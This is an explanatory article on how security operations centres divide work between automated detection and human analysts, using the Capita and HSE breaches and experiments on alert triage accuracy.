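# Analyst-on-the-loop security operations centres: dividing work between automated detection and human review

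## How a security operations centre works and where the analyst can stand

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, investigates suspicious activity and responds to it. Some large organisations run their own, and others pay an outside firm. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the operational focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC's wider functions include gathering intelligence on attackers and hunting for intruders.

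Software does most of the monitoring, because even a small network can produce more log entries in a day than one person could read in months. People then review some or all of what the software finds and decide on some or all of the responses. An organisation can require the software to wait for a person's approval before it acts, which is called having a human in the loop. Or it can let the software act immediately while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action, which is called having an analyst on the loop. Waiting for approval gives an attacker more time, but software that acts without it will sometimes disconnect a machine that had nothing wrong with it.

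### From log entry to containment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone in a finance department opens an invoice that came by email. The document starts a script, which contacts a server that no computer in the company has contacted before. The mail server logged the message, the laptop logged the new process, and the firewall logged the outgoing connection, so each log contains part of what happened.

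Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the laptop itself, where it looks for malicious behaviour and can isolate the machine by cutting it off from the rest of the network. A security information and event management (SIEM) system centrally collects logs from many machines. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security agency, explains in *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) that a SIEM compares those logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules and filters to them. In this case, a rule might raise an alert when an office document starts a script and the same machine then contacts an unfamiliar address.

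That rule works only if the SIEM can join the laptop's log to the firewall's. One log may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and two devices may record the same second in different time zones, so engineers first have to standardise the field names and timestamps. Missing logs also limit detection. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers (the servers that manage user accounts). The SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two, and reviewing every alert won't catch an attack that raised none.

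If the rule fires, the alert joins a queue. An analyst then performs triage, the first decision on whether to close the alert, investigate it further or escalate it. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts do triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, add a fourth tier for policy and for major decisions during incidents such as a ransomware outbreak.

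In the finance case, the Tier 1 analyst sees that the employee has no reason to run scripts, so they escalate the alert. A Tier 2 analyst finds two more alerts from the same laptop, groups all three into one incident, and works out what the script did. The next step is containment, an action that stops the attack spreading. The analyst could do this by hand, isolating the laptop from the EDR console, disabling the employee's account in another tool and blocking the server's address in a third. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can run those steps together from a playbook, a scripted sequence for one type of alert.

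ASD's ACSC recommends getting the SIEM to work well before adopting SOAR, and considers SOAR usually unsuitable for an organisation without an experienced security team. A badly configured SOAR playbook can treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and shut down a service that people need.

### In, on and out of the loop

The possible arrangements differ in what happens if the analyst does nothing when the playbook is ready to isolate the laptop.

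An analyst is in the loop if the playbook waits for their approval before taking a compromised laptop offline, and the attacker can keep working during the wait. The analyst is on the loop if the playbook takes the laptop offline without waiting, while the analyst sees the action and can stop or reverse it. The analyst is out of the loop if the laptop goes offline and nobody is following the case, though someone might find it later in an audit.

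The question draws a sharp line only between being in the loop and being on or out of it. An analyst is on the loop rather than out of it if they see an action soon enough to change its result, which is a matter of degree. An analyst who receives 400 notifications a shift and reads none of them is out of the loop in practice, regardless of the organisation's policy.

By the same test, the analyst is on the loop if a system announces an action, counts down five minutes and goes ahead unless the analyst cancels. This can look like approval because the analyst can step in before anything happens, but the system doesn't need a response to proceed.

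The literature does not use these words consistently. Mohsin and colleagues set out five levels of autonomy for a SOC. They use "on the loop" both for a level at which the software acts by itself and for one at which it waits for approval.

| Level in Mohsin and colleagues | What the software does | If the analyst does nothing | Their label | Position by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond showing logs | No response | Manual | In the loop |
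| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | No response | In control | In the loop |
| 2 | Prepares the response and waits for approval of critical actions | Critical actions do not happen | On the loop | In the loop for those actions |
| 3 | Acts, and refers uncertain cases to an analyst | The action goes ahead | On the loop | On the loop |
| 4 | Runs the whole response, with periodic audits | The action goes ahead | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |

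Their Level 2 example shows why the test has to apply to individual actions rather than a whole SOC. The SOAR platform starts isolating endpoints when it detects malware, but requires confirmation before it acts on critical servers or privileged accounts. The analyst can therefore be on the loop for a laptop and in the loop for a critical server during the same incident.

Mohsin and colleagues also put the relation into a formula. Autonomy *A* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the complexity of the task *C*, its risk *R* and the analyst's trust in the system *T*, with two weights λ₁ and λ₂:

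A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Human involvement is the remainder, H = 1 − A. With middling trust (T = 0.5), a complexity of 0.5, a risk of 0.8 and both weights at 0.5, autonomy comes to 0.675. The formula sensibly gives harder and riskier tasks less autonomy, and more trust raises it. But at full trust the last bracket is zero, so autonomy is 1 however high the risk. Wrongly isolating a hospital's records server does the same harm whether or not the analysts trusted the tool that did it. A single scale also hides the change that matters most for speed. Level 2 sits at about 0.4 to 0.6 and Level 3 at about 0.7 to 0.8, but somewhere between them the analyst's silence stops blocking an action and starts allowing it.

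### Automating one function and not another

The idea that an operator's control varies with the degree of automation has roots in work on remote-controlled machinery. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and examined this relationship. The operator of one experimental arm of the period was on the loop in the sense used here, because they could store a series of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, start it and watch, and interrupt the arm by pressing a stop button or pulling the control stick.

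*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates two design decisions: which functions to automate, and then how far to automate each one. In a SOC, the three functions that matter most here are gathering evidence, judging whether it shows an attack, and acting on that judgement.

A SOC can automate evidence gathering, the verdict and the response in almost any combination. One SOC might have software collect every relevant log, leave the verdict to an analyst, and run the containment script when the analyst clicks. Another might let its EDR software do all three for known malware. A third might have an AI agent (a language model that chooses and runs its own sequence of tool calls) gather the evidence and draft the verdict, but require a person to approve every action. A SOC therefore has no single level of automation,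 and a tool that speeds up evidence gathering may barely speed up containment.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than merely reducing it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". An analyst on the loop can end up in such a job, because the software is right most of the time but the analyst must still notice the rare case in which it has cut off the wrong machine.

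### The four parts of response time

Splitting the time from alert to containment into four parts helps locate the human check. First the alert waits in the queue, then an analyst investigates it, then someone approves the response, and finally the tools execute it.

In an invented timeline for the finance case, the alert appears at 09:00 and an analyst opens it at 09:40. By 09:55 the team has concluded that the laptop should come off the network. The duty manager is in a meeting and doesn't approve the isolation until 10:20, and the playbook finishes by 10:21. Containment takes 81 minutes: 40 in the queue, 15 of investigation, 25 waiting for approval and 1 of execution.

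A tool that halves the investigation time saves seven and a half minutes, about 9% of the total. Pre-authorising isolation, so that people approve it in advance for a defined class of cases, saves the 25 minutes of approval, or 31%. Letting the software isolate the laptop as soon as the alert appears removes 80 of the 81 minutes before containment. The investigation still takes 15 minutes, but the laptop is offline while the analyst does it. People who disagree about whether human validation slows a response may be counting different delays, either the 25 minutes for approval or all 80 minutes.

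Published measures make this even less clear. Mean time to resolution (MTTR) is the average time to close an incident, but Mohsin and colleagues use MTTR to mean "Mean Time to Respond". If the team rebuilds the laptop and closes the finance incident at 16:00, the time to resolution is seven hours. The time from alert to containment is 81 minutes, or 41 if the team starts the clock when an analyst opens the alert. All of these figures are correct, but comparing two SOCs that measure differently is nearly useless.

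Averages can also hide slow responses to real attacks. If a script closes 990 harmless alerts in one minute each, and 10 real attacks take five hours each to contain, the mean across all 1,000 alerts is about four minutes. A SOC could truthfully report that figure even though every attack took five hours to contain.

Breakout time is the time an attacker takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. If the team contains the intrusion before then, it has one machine to clean, but after that it has to work out how far the attacker got. Breakout time runs from the compromise, whereas the SOC usually measures its own response from the alert. A 20-minute response is therefore too slow for a 30-minute breakout time if the alert came 15 minutes after the compromise.

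### Why the queue is long

The 40 minutes in the queue were an invention, but the reason for queues is arithmetic. Say that an organisation's systems record 1,000,000 events a day and 10 of them are malicious. The detector is good: it catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It therefore raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false positives, alerts that harmless activity has set off. The chance that any given alert is real is

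9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

At ten minutes each, reviewing the day's 1,009 alerts takes about 168 hours, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. The tenth malicious event raises no alert, so analysts cannot find it by reviewing alerts, however they organise the work.

Even if the detector caught all 10 malicious events, the chance that an alert is real would still be only about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave roughly 100 false alerts and 18 hours of work. Because harmless events far outnumber malicious ones, the false-alarm rate largely determines both the share of alerts that are real and the amount of work they create.

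The argument goes back to a 1999 conference paper by Axelsson, published in a journal in 2000 as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to a small network with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching 10 records. He calculated that even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms would be real. He also assumed that a security officer would stop taking alarms seriously if half of them were false. No computer security experiments existed to support this, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, and considered 50% a generous allowance.

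The skew in real SOCs may be worse than in the worked example. Yang and colleagues, cited by Ndichu and colleagues, found that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at a single large operation were linked to true attacks. More general figures are less precise. Drawing on various studies, Mohsin and colleagues put the share of false positives at up to 99% in one passage, 90% in another and up to 80% in a third.

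Twelve analysts on eight-hour shifts supply 96 hours of work a day, but the example needs 168. The backlog grows by 72 hours of work every day, and alerts wait longer until analysts stop looking at some of them. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, or relying on the severity scores that their tools supply. An attacker can hide among the alerts they skip. If each alert took five minutes, the same twelve people could clear the day's work with 12 hours to spare. Faster investigation can therefore shorten the queue by far more than it shortens each investigation.

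The same numbers limit what an organisation can let software do without approval. If the detector in the example triggered isolation on every alert, it would respond wrongly about 1,000 times a day and correctly 9 times. A narrower trigger might catch only 3 of the 10 malicious events and misfire on one harmless event in a million. Software could act on those four alerts immediately, containing three attacks within seconds but making one wrongful isolation. The other 1,005 alerts, including six real attacks, would still be in the queue and would take more than 167 hours of analysts' time. To shorten that queue, the organisation also has to automate some of the work of judging alerts.

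## Capita, 2023: an alert that waited 58 hours for an analyst

Capita, a British outsourcing company, administers more than 600 pension schemes. In March 2023 its software detected an intruder within minutes, but the alert waited in a queue, and more than two days passed before anyone disconnected the infected laptop from the network. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, fined two Capita companies £14 million in total. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) reconstructs the attack from an investigation by Microsoft and Capita's own post-incident report.

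### From one laptop to 6.7 million people's records

At 07:52 on 22 March an employee's laptop downloaded a malicious JavaScript file. Capita never established how, but the file most likely came from a web page that installed it without the employee noticing. The attacker then downloaded Qakbot, which steals information and often precedes ransomware, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial remote-access tool sold for testing defences but widely misused by criminals.

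| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | The laptop downloads the malicious file | 8 minutes before |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Capita's EDR software raises a high-priority alert | 0 |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | An automatic message warns the SOC of a missed response target | 50 minutes |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs on to another device as a domain administrator | 4 hours 21 minutes |
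| 23 March, 13:06 | Security software detects Qakbot collecting passwords from the laptop's browsers | 29 hours 6 minutes |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the laptop | 58 hours 7 minutes |
| 28 March | Capita takes three more devices offline | 6 days |
| 29 March, 09:22 | Capita starts its major-incident process | 7 days |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying data out | 7 days |
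| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker starts deploying ransomware | Almost 9 days |

The 12:21 entry matters most because a domain administrator account gives control over the computers and user accounts in a whole section of a company's network. From then on the attacker no longer depended on the laptop, so quarantining it two days later did not remove the attacker from the network. Over the following days the attacker explored the network with Cobalt Strike and BloodHound, a program that maps the routes from one account to more powerful ones.

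On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied out about 975 gigabytes of data, including records on 6,656,037 people. Depending on the person, the records included passport scans, bank details, health information or criminal record checks. The ransomware followed overnight, along with a forced password reset on 59,359 accounts. Capita did not restore its last systems until mid-June. The ICO accepted that the evidence did not show significant actual harm to the people concerned, but counted the potential for harm against Capita.

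### One analyst per shift

Capita ranked its alerts from P1, the most urgent, to P4. This alert was a P2, and Capita aimed to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour. That target was typical. The ICO looked up 16 other managed SOC services on the government's online marketplace, and their targets for equivalent alerts ranged from 15 minutes to four hours, with a mean of just over an hour.

Capita's performance against the target was very poor, on figures that the company itself supplied:

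| Month | P2 alerts answered within the target |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | 26.4% |
| December 2022 | 23.1% |
| January 2023 | 19.3% |
| February 2023 | 28.6% |
| March 2023 | 24.8% |

Late responses to P2 alerts were normal. This alert was different because a real attacker had triggered it and the response came 57 hours late.

The SOC often had a single analyst on each shift. The ICO considered three typical for an organisation of Capita's size, and cited studies suggesting three to five for a SOC that handles about 200 alerts a day. Managers already knew that the SOC was struggling. In January 2023, two months before the attack, Capita approved a case for more investment that had been put forward in September 2022.

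Capita attributed the delay to the SOC having far more alerts than usual. Alert numbers did rise in the first three weeks of March, when the daily number of P2 alerts was double the average and the total number of alerts was up by 22%. But the SOC had met its target even less often in December and January, when it had fewer alerts. The analyst also had no more urgent case to handle, since no P1 alerts were open at the time of the alert.

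The company also objected to being judged against its one-hour target, because it had set the target itself, deliberately high, and no contract or regulation required it to respond that quickly. The ICO replied that data protection law requires appropriate security measures, and that it was entitled to look at whether Capita's measures worked. Whoever is right about the law, a 58-hour response would have missed even the slowest of the 16 other targets by more than two days.

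In 2024, Capita blamed the number of alerts for the delay and described its target as deliberately high. In June 2025, facing a proposed £45 million in fines, it challenged the regulator's right to comment on the target. It settled that October, admitting the infringements in full and agreeing not to appeal.

### What the software did, and what it could have done

The software automatically detected the malicious activity, sent an alert to the SIEM, created a task for an analyst and pointed to the relevant playbook, which Capita called Runbook 5. The alert identified the laptop's network address and included the phrases "Threat Alert – High", "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", so an analyst could quickly have seen that it deserved attention.

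Whether the software also intervened is disputed. Capita told the ICO in 2025 that its EDR had immediately stopped the malicious process. It said the SOC could not immediately take the laptop off the network at that time, and had raised a ticket for someone to remove it. If this account is right, it is wrong to say that nothing happened for 58 hours. But Capita had not mentioned the stopped process in its 2024 answers, even when asked what preventive action it had taken, and the incident log did not settle the matter.

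Even if Capita's later account is right, the process had already run for long enough to download Qakbot and Cobalt Strike, so killing it came too late to keep the attacker out. The laptop was still connected, and a person had to disconnect it.

The ICO concluded that Capita could have dealt with the incident with its existing tools, had it configured them properly and responded promptly. The ICO relied on the manufacturer's data sheet, which advertises preconfigured responses and lists quarantining a machine as an available action. It also thought the software should have raised the alert to P1 on detecting Qakbot and Cobalt Strike. A data sheet is sales material and doesn't prove that automatic isolation would have worked on Capita's network. Still, the SOC quarantined the laptop by remote command on 24 March, so the function existed by then. It is unclear whether it was unavailable on the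 22nd and, if so, why.

### Where the 58 hours went

Approval is the easiest of the four parts of response time to rule out, because nothing in the ICO's timeline suggests that an analyst recommended isolation and then waited for a manager to agree. The timeline also has no entry for an analyst opening the alert before 18:07 on 24 March, when the SOC quarantined the laptop and changed the alert's status. The alert most likely spent nearly all of the 58 hours waiting in the queue.

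If Capita's account of the ticket is right, the SOC asked for the laptop's removal soon after the alert. In that case, the SOC had already decided on containment and the delay came in carrying out the decision. That would be a different organisational failure, which hiring more analysts would not have fixed.

On either account, there is no sign that anyone spent two days weighing the evidence, so the Capita case is poor evidence that human validation is slow. It does show what can happen when containment depends on a person and nobody is available. If validation had taken 15 minutes, as in the earlier invented example, a better tool would have saved a few minutes out of 58 hours.

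Capita said it escalated the case on 24 March because of a second warning, which detected credential dumping (the theft of stored passwords). If this was the detection made at 13:06 the day before, Capita took 29 hours to respond even to this stronger evidence.

The investigation that followed seems to have been too narrow. Capita told the employee to run an antivirus scan and change passwords. On 28 March it removed the JavaScript file, the scan came back clean, and the laptop rejoined the network. Runbook 5 required analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had checked. When the SOC quarantined the laptop, the attacker had been using the administrator account for two days, and the data theft was still almost five days away. A wider search on 24 March might have found that account in time to prevent the theft.

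### What isolation at 08:00 would have changed

The ICO found, on the balance of probabilities, that a response within an hour, or at the very least within four, would have contained the attacker and prevented the data theft. The finding rests on the 4 hours and 21 minutes between the alert and the administrator logon. The inference is sensible but not certain, because the logon shows only when the attacker used the account on another device, and they may have obtained the password earlier. But a stolen password is of limited use to an attacker who has lost their only connection to the network, and the timeline shows no second connection before 12:21.

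Besides the slow isolation, the ICO faulted Capita for not separating its administrator accounts into tiers. Tiers would have made it harder for an attacker to get from an ordinary laptop to control of the network. Penetration testers, specialists hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, had reported this problem by August 2022. With better separation, the attacker might have needed days to reach a powerful account, and a late response might still have been good enough.

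If Capita had pre-authorised the software to isolate ordinary laptops on a P2 alert, the affected laptop would have gone offline at about 08:00, more than four hours before the administrator logon. The alert could then have waited 58 hours with far less harm, because the attacker would have been confined to a disconnected machine.

Pre-authorisation would also have disconnected some harmless laptops. The ICO redacted Capita's daily alert numbers, and without those and the share that were false positives, outsiders cannot work out how many employees would have been affected. Reconnecting a laptop also takes a person. With one analyst on shift and three quarters of P2 alerts missing the target, some employees could have waited a long time to get their machines back. Pre-authorisation would therefore have moved part of the delay from containing attackers to releasing harmless machines, which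 is probably a good trade for office laptops.

A narrower rule would have disconnected fewer people. Capita could, for example, have authorised isolation only when the software recognised a known dangerous program such as Qakbot. However, Capita said it did not connect the JavaScript file with Qakbot when the file was detected, so this rule might not have fired at 08:00. A rule based on the alert's severity would have isolated the laptop without anyone having to identify the malware.

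As a compromise, the system could have given the analyst the first 50 minutes to object and then isolated the laptop at 08:50, instead of sending the SOC another warning. This would still have been three and a half hours before the administrator logon. But at the March response rate, the analyst would have missed the deadline for about three alerts in four, so the delay would have filtered out few mistakes and the software would have isolated nearly as many machines as it would have without waiting.

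Even a one-hour wait would have been safe here only because this attacker was fairly slow. The ICO cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of 1 hour 58 minutes for the average breakout time.

### Ireland's Health Service Executive, 2021

The main problem at Capita was that nobody acted on the alert. In the attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) two years earlier, people responded to some alerts, occasionally on the same day, but misunderstood them.

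The HSE runs Ireland's public health services, and in 2021 it had more than 70,000 computers and other devices. After Conti ransomware disabled its systems, its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file sent by email. On 31 March the antivirus software on the employee's workstation detected Cobalt Strike and the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, both common in ransomware attacks. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the malicious commands without blocking them.

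The HSE had also set the antivirus on its servers to report threats without blocking them, which left people to read the reports and respond. PwC found that nobody monitored the antivirus around the clock, and that the HSE had no trained analysts, in-house or in an outside SOC, who could investigate its alerts.

After a quiet April, the attacker moved to the servers on 7 May. The antivirus detected Cobalt Strike on six of them that day, but the HSE did not notice until 12 May, when its outside security provider emailed about alerts on two servers and asked for full scans. Staff confirmed the same day that they had run the scans. On 13 May the provider wrote again about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. This was a weak remedy because the attacker had already arranged to keep access after a restart, at least on the first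 workstation.

The HSE and a hospital's security provider made similar mistakes with other warnings. A hospital on the same network, which PwC calls Hospital A, told the HSE on 12 May that suspicious activity seemed to be coming from the HSE's systems. The HSE investigated the next day and concluded that the hospital was attacking it. Another, Hospital C, had asked its security provider on 10 May whether Cobalt Strike alerts were a concern. The provider answered that the risk was low because the antivirus had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the files on two systems.

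At about 01:00 on 14 May, the attacker launched the ransomware. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted 80% of the IT environment. The HSE switched off all its systems to contain the attack, and many clinicians went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months.

Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), put the HSE's time to detect the attack at 57 days, counted from the first infection to the ransomware. The HSE's antivirus software made its first detection after 13 days, so for the other 44 days it held evidence of an attack that staff did not know was happening. "Time to detect" can mean either figure, but only the longer one includes the time staff took to recognise the attack.

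Blocking mode might have interrupted the attacker on 31 March, but it would have been unreliable on its own. The first workstation's antivirus had not received new malware definitions for over a year. During the same attack, Hospital A's antivirus deleted malware from several systems, while Hospital C's let some through. PwC advised against relying on antivirus alone because modern attackers have tools and techniques that it does not reliably stop.

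Two organisations did much better against the same attacker. Hospital A called in incident-response specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. Ireland's Department of Health received a warning from its security provider on 13 May, the day before the ransomware attack, and had EDR software installed on most of its systems in time to stop the ransomware from running there. Both organisations recognised the alerts as signs of an attack and brought in people who knew how to contain one. PwC judged that a similar response would probably have prevented the widespread encryption at the HSE.

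## Experiments on how accurately analysts judge alerts

A person who approves or reverses the software's actions makes a response safer only if their judgement is usually right. At the HSE, several people judged genuine signs of an attack to be harmless. Researchers have tried to measure how often analysts make that mistake, and their results depend on which alerts they chose, who took part, and who decided which alerts were real.

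An analyst can have high overall accuracy and still make the mistakes that matter most. In the earlier example with 9 true alerts among 1,009, an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time but miss every attack. The share of real attacks an analyst recognises, called sensitivity, and the share of harmless alerts they dismiss are more useful measures.

### What analysts count as a false positive

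For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. One lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is the best-known number in the field, but it was the analyst's own estimate, and the researchers did not check it against a count of alerts. Survey respondents' figures for their own work varied widely. One reported finding a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

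The interviewees also disagreed about what a false positive is. Some used the term only for an alert with no real security event behind it. Others also included what one incident responder called a "benign trigger", where the rule detects what it was written to detect but the activity has a legitimate business reason. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will flood the SOC with alerts if a customer has accepted the risk of running them on hundreds of machines.

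Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, so it does not measure how often the tools were wrong. The distinction affects whether a SOC can shorten its queue by improving its detection rules. A better rule would help a customer whose furniture sales kept setting off an alert for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a database command. But improving the Java rule would not reveal which customers have accepted the risk.

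Analysts often lack the local knowledge they need to recognise a benign trigger. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. The networking team, who sat next to them, didn't know either. Outside providers have even more difficulty, because customers may withhold logs or network diagrams. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general security expertise did.

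### Twelve analysts and six past cases

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese tested twelve full-time analysts on alerts from their own SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge whether the alarms in six cases from a few weeks earlier were true or false, and to explain each decision. They could use their usual SIEM and the database describing each machine, but not AI.

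The participants decided correctly 60 times out of 72, or 83%, but dismissing every case would have scored 67%, because the researchers graded four of the six cases as false positives.

| Case | Graded as | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Connection to an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
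| Windows connectivity check | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Real | 10 | 4 |

On the two real attacks, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions, or 79%. Of the other five answers, four dismissed an attack and one was blank. One participant justified a verdict with "action was prevented, it is OK". Similar reasoning led Hospital C's security provider to call the hospital's Cobalt Strike alerts low-risk.

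Analysts were much better at making decisions than at explaining them. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation, according to the paper's total, though its case-by-case results add up to 23. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, but only one could say why it had raised an alert. Some participants confirmed that they had gone by whether a case felt normal. This approach can fail when an attacker's activity also feels normal, and it leaves a colleague who has to check the decision with no reasoning to review.

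Confidence and experience predicted performance poorly. One of the three weakest participants was highly confident and finished in 18 minutes without looking at the detailed fields in each alert. The strongest compared several log fields and checked the SIEM against the machine database. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they wanted was in the SIEM and the database, and they hadn't found it in the roughly five minutes they had for each case.

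The paper's answer key lists the Windows connectivity check as a false positive, but a footnote says the machine should never have produced that traffic and calls it a true alarm. If the footnote is right, nine of the answers marked correct dismissed a real problem, and the overall score falls to 75%.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate incidents, gives higher figures for human analysts. It reports that Tier 2 analysts detect 85–90% of true positives and reject 70–80% of false positives, and attributes these ranges to operational data from SOCs. Such data can overstate analysts' accuracy, because an attack that nobody recognised isn't recorded as a miss.

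### Giving the investigation a structure

The strongest analysts in that study checked several sources before deciding. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested whether a SOC could teach this habit. They worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven to write a 13-step process that sets out what to examine but leaves the verdict to the analyst. It has four stages. The analyst first checks whether the alert is relevant to the customer, then reviews earlier and surrounding alerts, then examines the logs and the affected machine, and finally assesses whether an attack took place and succeeded.

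The participants were ten Tier 1 analysts, all student interns who worked at the SOC for four to six months. Each judged 80 alerts from a real customer's network, into which the researchers had injected recorded malware attacks. Five analysts followed the process and five worked as usual. A Tier 2 analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 of the experiment's 200 alerts.

The analysts who followed the process were right 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the others. The whole difference came from alerts that deserved escalation. Analysts who followed the process recognised 39 of these 44 alerts (88.6%), while the others recognised 29 (65.9%). Each group correctly dismissed 53 of the 56 harmless alerts.

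Analysts without the process often dismissed an alert after a single check. One dismissed a connection to a botnet's control server because it contained fewer than 50 packets, but that threshold was for repeated password guessing, not botnets.

The paper's main claim, that analysts using the process were "2.5 times more likely" to be accurate, refers to odds. The probability of a correct answer rose by ten percentage points. Some of that increase may have had other causes, because the researchers did not assign people at random. The first five interns to arrive got the process and additional training, and the next five formed the comparison group. The groups were also so small that one or two weak analysts could make a large difference. In the comparison group, one person recognised 9 of 11 alerts that needed escalation and another only 3 of 8. The 13 steps may also have slowed each investigation,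 but the researchers did not measure time.

Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of an approval step's effects. The narrow trigger in the earlier example proposed four isolations a day, three of them right and one wrong. An approver as accurate as the comparison group would stop the wrong isolation 95% of the time, but would also refuse an average of one right isolation a day. An approver as accurate as the group with the process would refuse a right one about every three days. Alerts from a narrow trigger are probably easier to judge than those in the experiment, so real approvers may do better. Still, approval adds delay, and approvers sometimes refuse an isolation that would have stopped an attack.

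### Rare attacks and frequent false positives

In the Eindhoven experiment, about one alert in nine came from an injected attack. The share is usually far lower in real queues, and people become worse at spotting things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated clerical job. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% (3, 15 or 60 emails) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy declined along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. The task was office email rather than alert triage, so the size of the effect in a SOC could be quite different.

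The "prevalence paradox" is that when an email filter improves and blocks more attacks, the person reading the email sees fewer of them and becomes more likely to miss the ones that get through. Similarly, an analyst who approves containment requests from software that is nearly always right could become more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

Axelsson had assumed that a security officer would stop taking alarms seriously once half of them were false. Layman and Roden compared that false alarm rate with a more realistic one. Their 51 participants came from two university security courses, computing mailing lists and the university's IT security office. Each judged 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", where a user logs in from two cities without enough time to travel between them. One group saw 25 real and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false.

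Both groups recognised most of the real alerts, with a median sensitivity of 83% in the first group and 86% in the second. But the median share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33%. Layman and Roden concluded that fewer false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate. Much of the fall is simple arithmetic, however. Suppose that someone escalates 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones, whichever group they are in:

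- With 25 real and 25 false alerts, they escalate 20 real and 5 false, so 80% of their escalations are correct.
- With 7 real and 43 false alerts, they escalate 5.6 real and 8.6 false on average, so 39% are correct.

This person judges alerts equally well in both groups. The senior analyst who receives the escalations still has to deal with many more mistakes, but the experiment is weak evidence that false positives made the participants worse at telling real alerts from false ones.

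The second group was also slower, averaging 21.4 seconds per alert against 15.6. Participants may have checked more carefully because they trusted the system less, or false alerts may take longer to judge. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Mean sensitivity fell from 78% to 69%, but the drop was not statistically significant. This does not contradict Sawyer and Hancock, because 14% of the alerts in the second group were real, whereas the email experiment went down to 1%. With only seven real alerts per person, the test could also easily have missed a moderate decline.

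Part of the prevalence effect may come from lack of practice. In a 2012 experiment that Layman and Roden also describe, Dutt and colleagues trained one group on simulated alerts that were 52% threats and another on alerts that were 12% threats. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% threats. The group that had trained on more threats detected more of them and raised fewer false alarms. This supports training analysts on batches with many attacks, even though their live queue will contain few.

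People's responses to an alarm also depend on how reliable they believe it is. In experiments outside security, operators who were told that an alarm was right 25% of the time responded to roughly 25% of its warnings. An operator who chose that 25% at random would ignore three quarters of the real warnings. Operators who can check a warning investigate more when they distrust the system, but those who cannot check tend to accept every warning or ignore them all.

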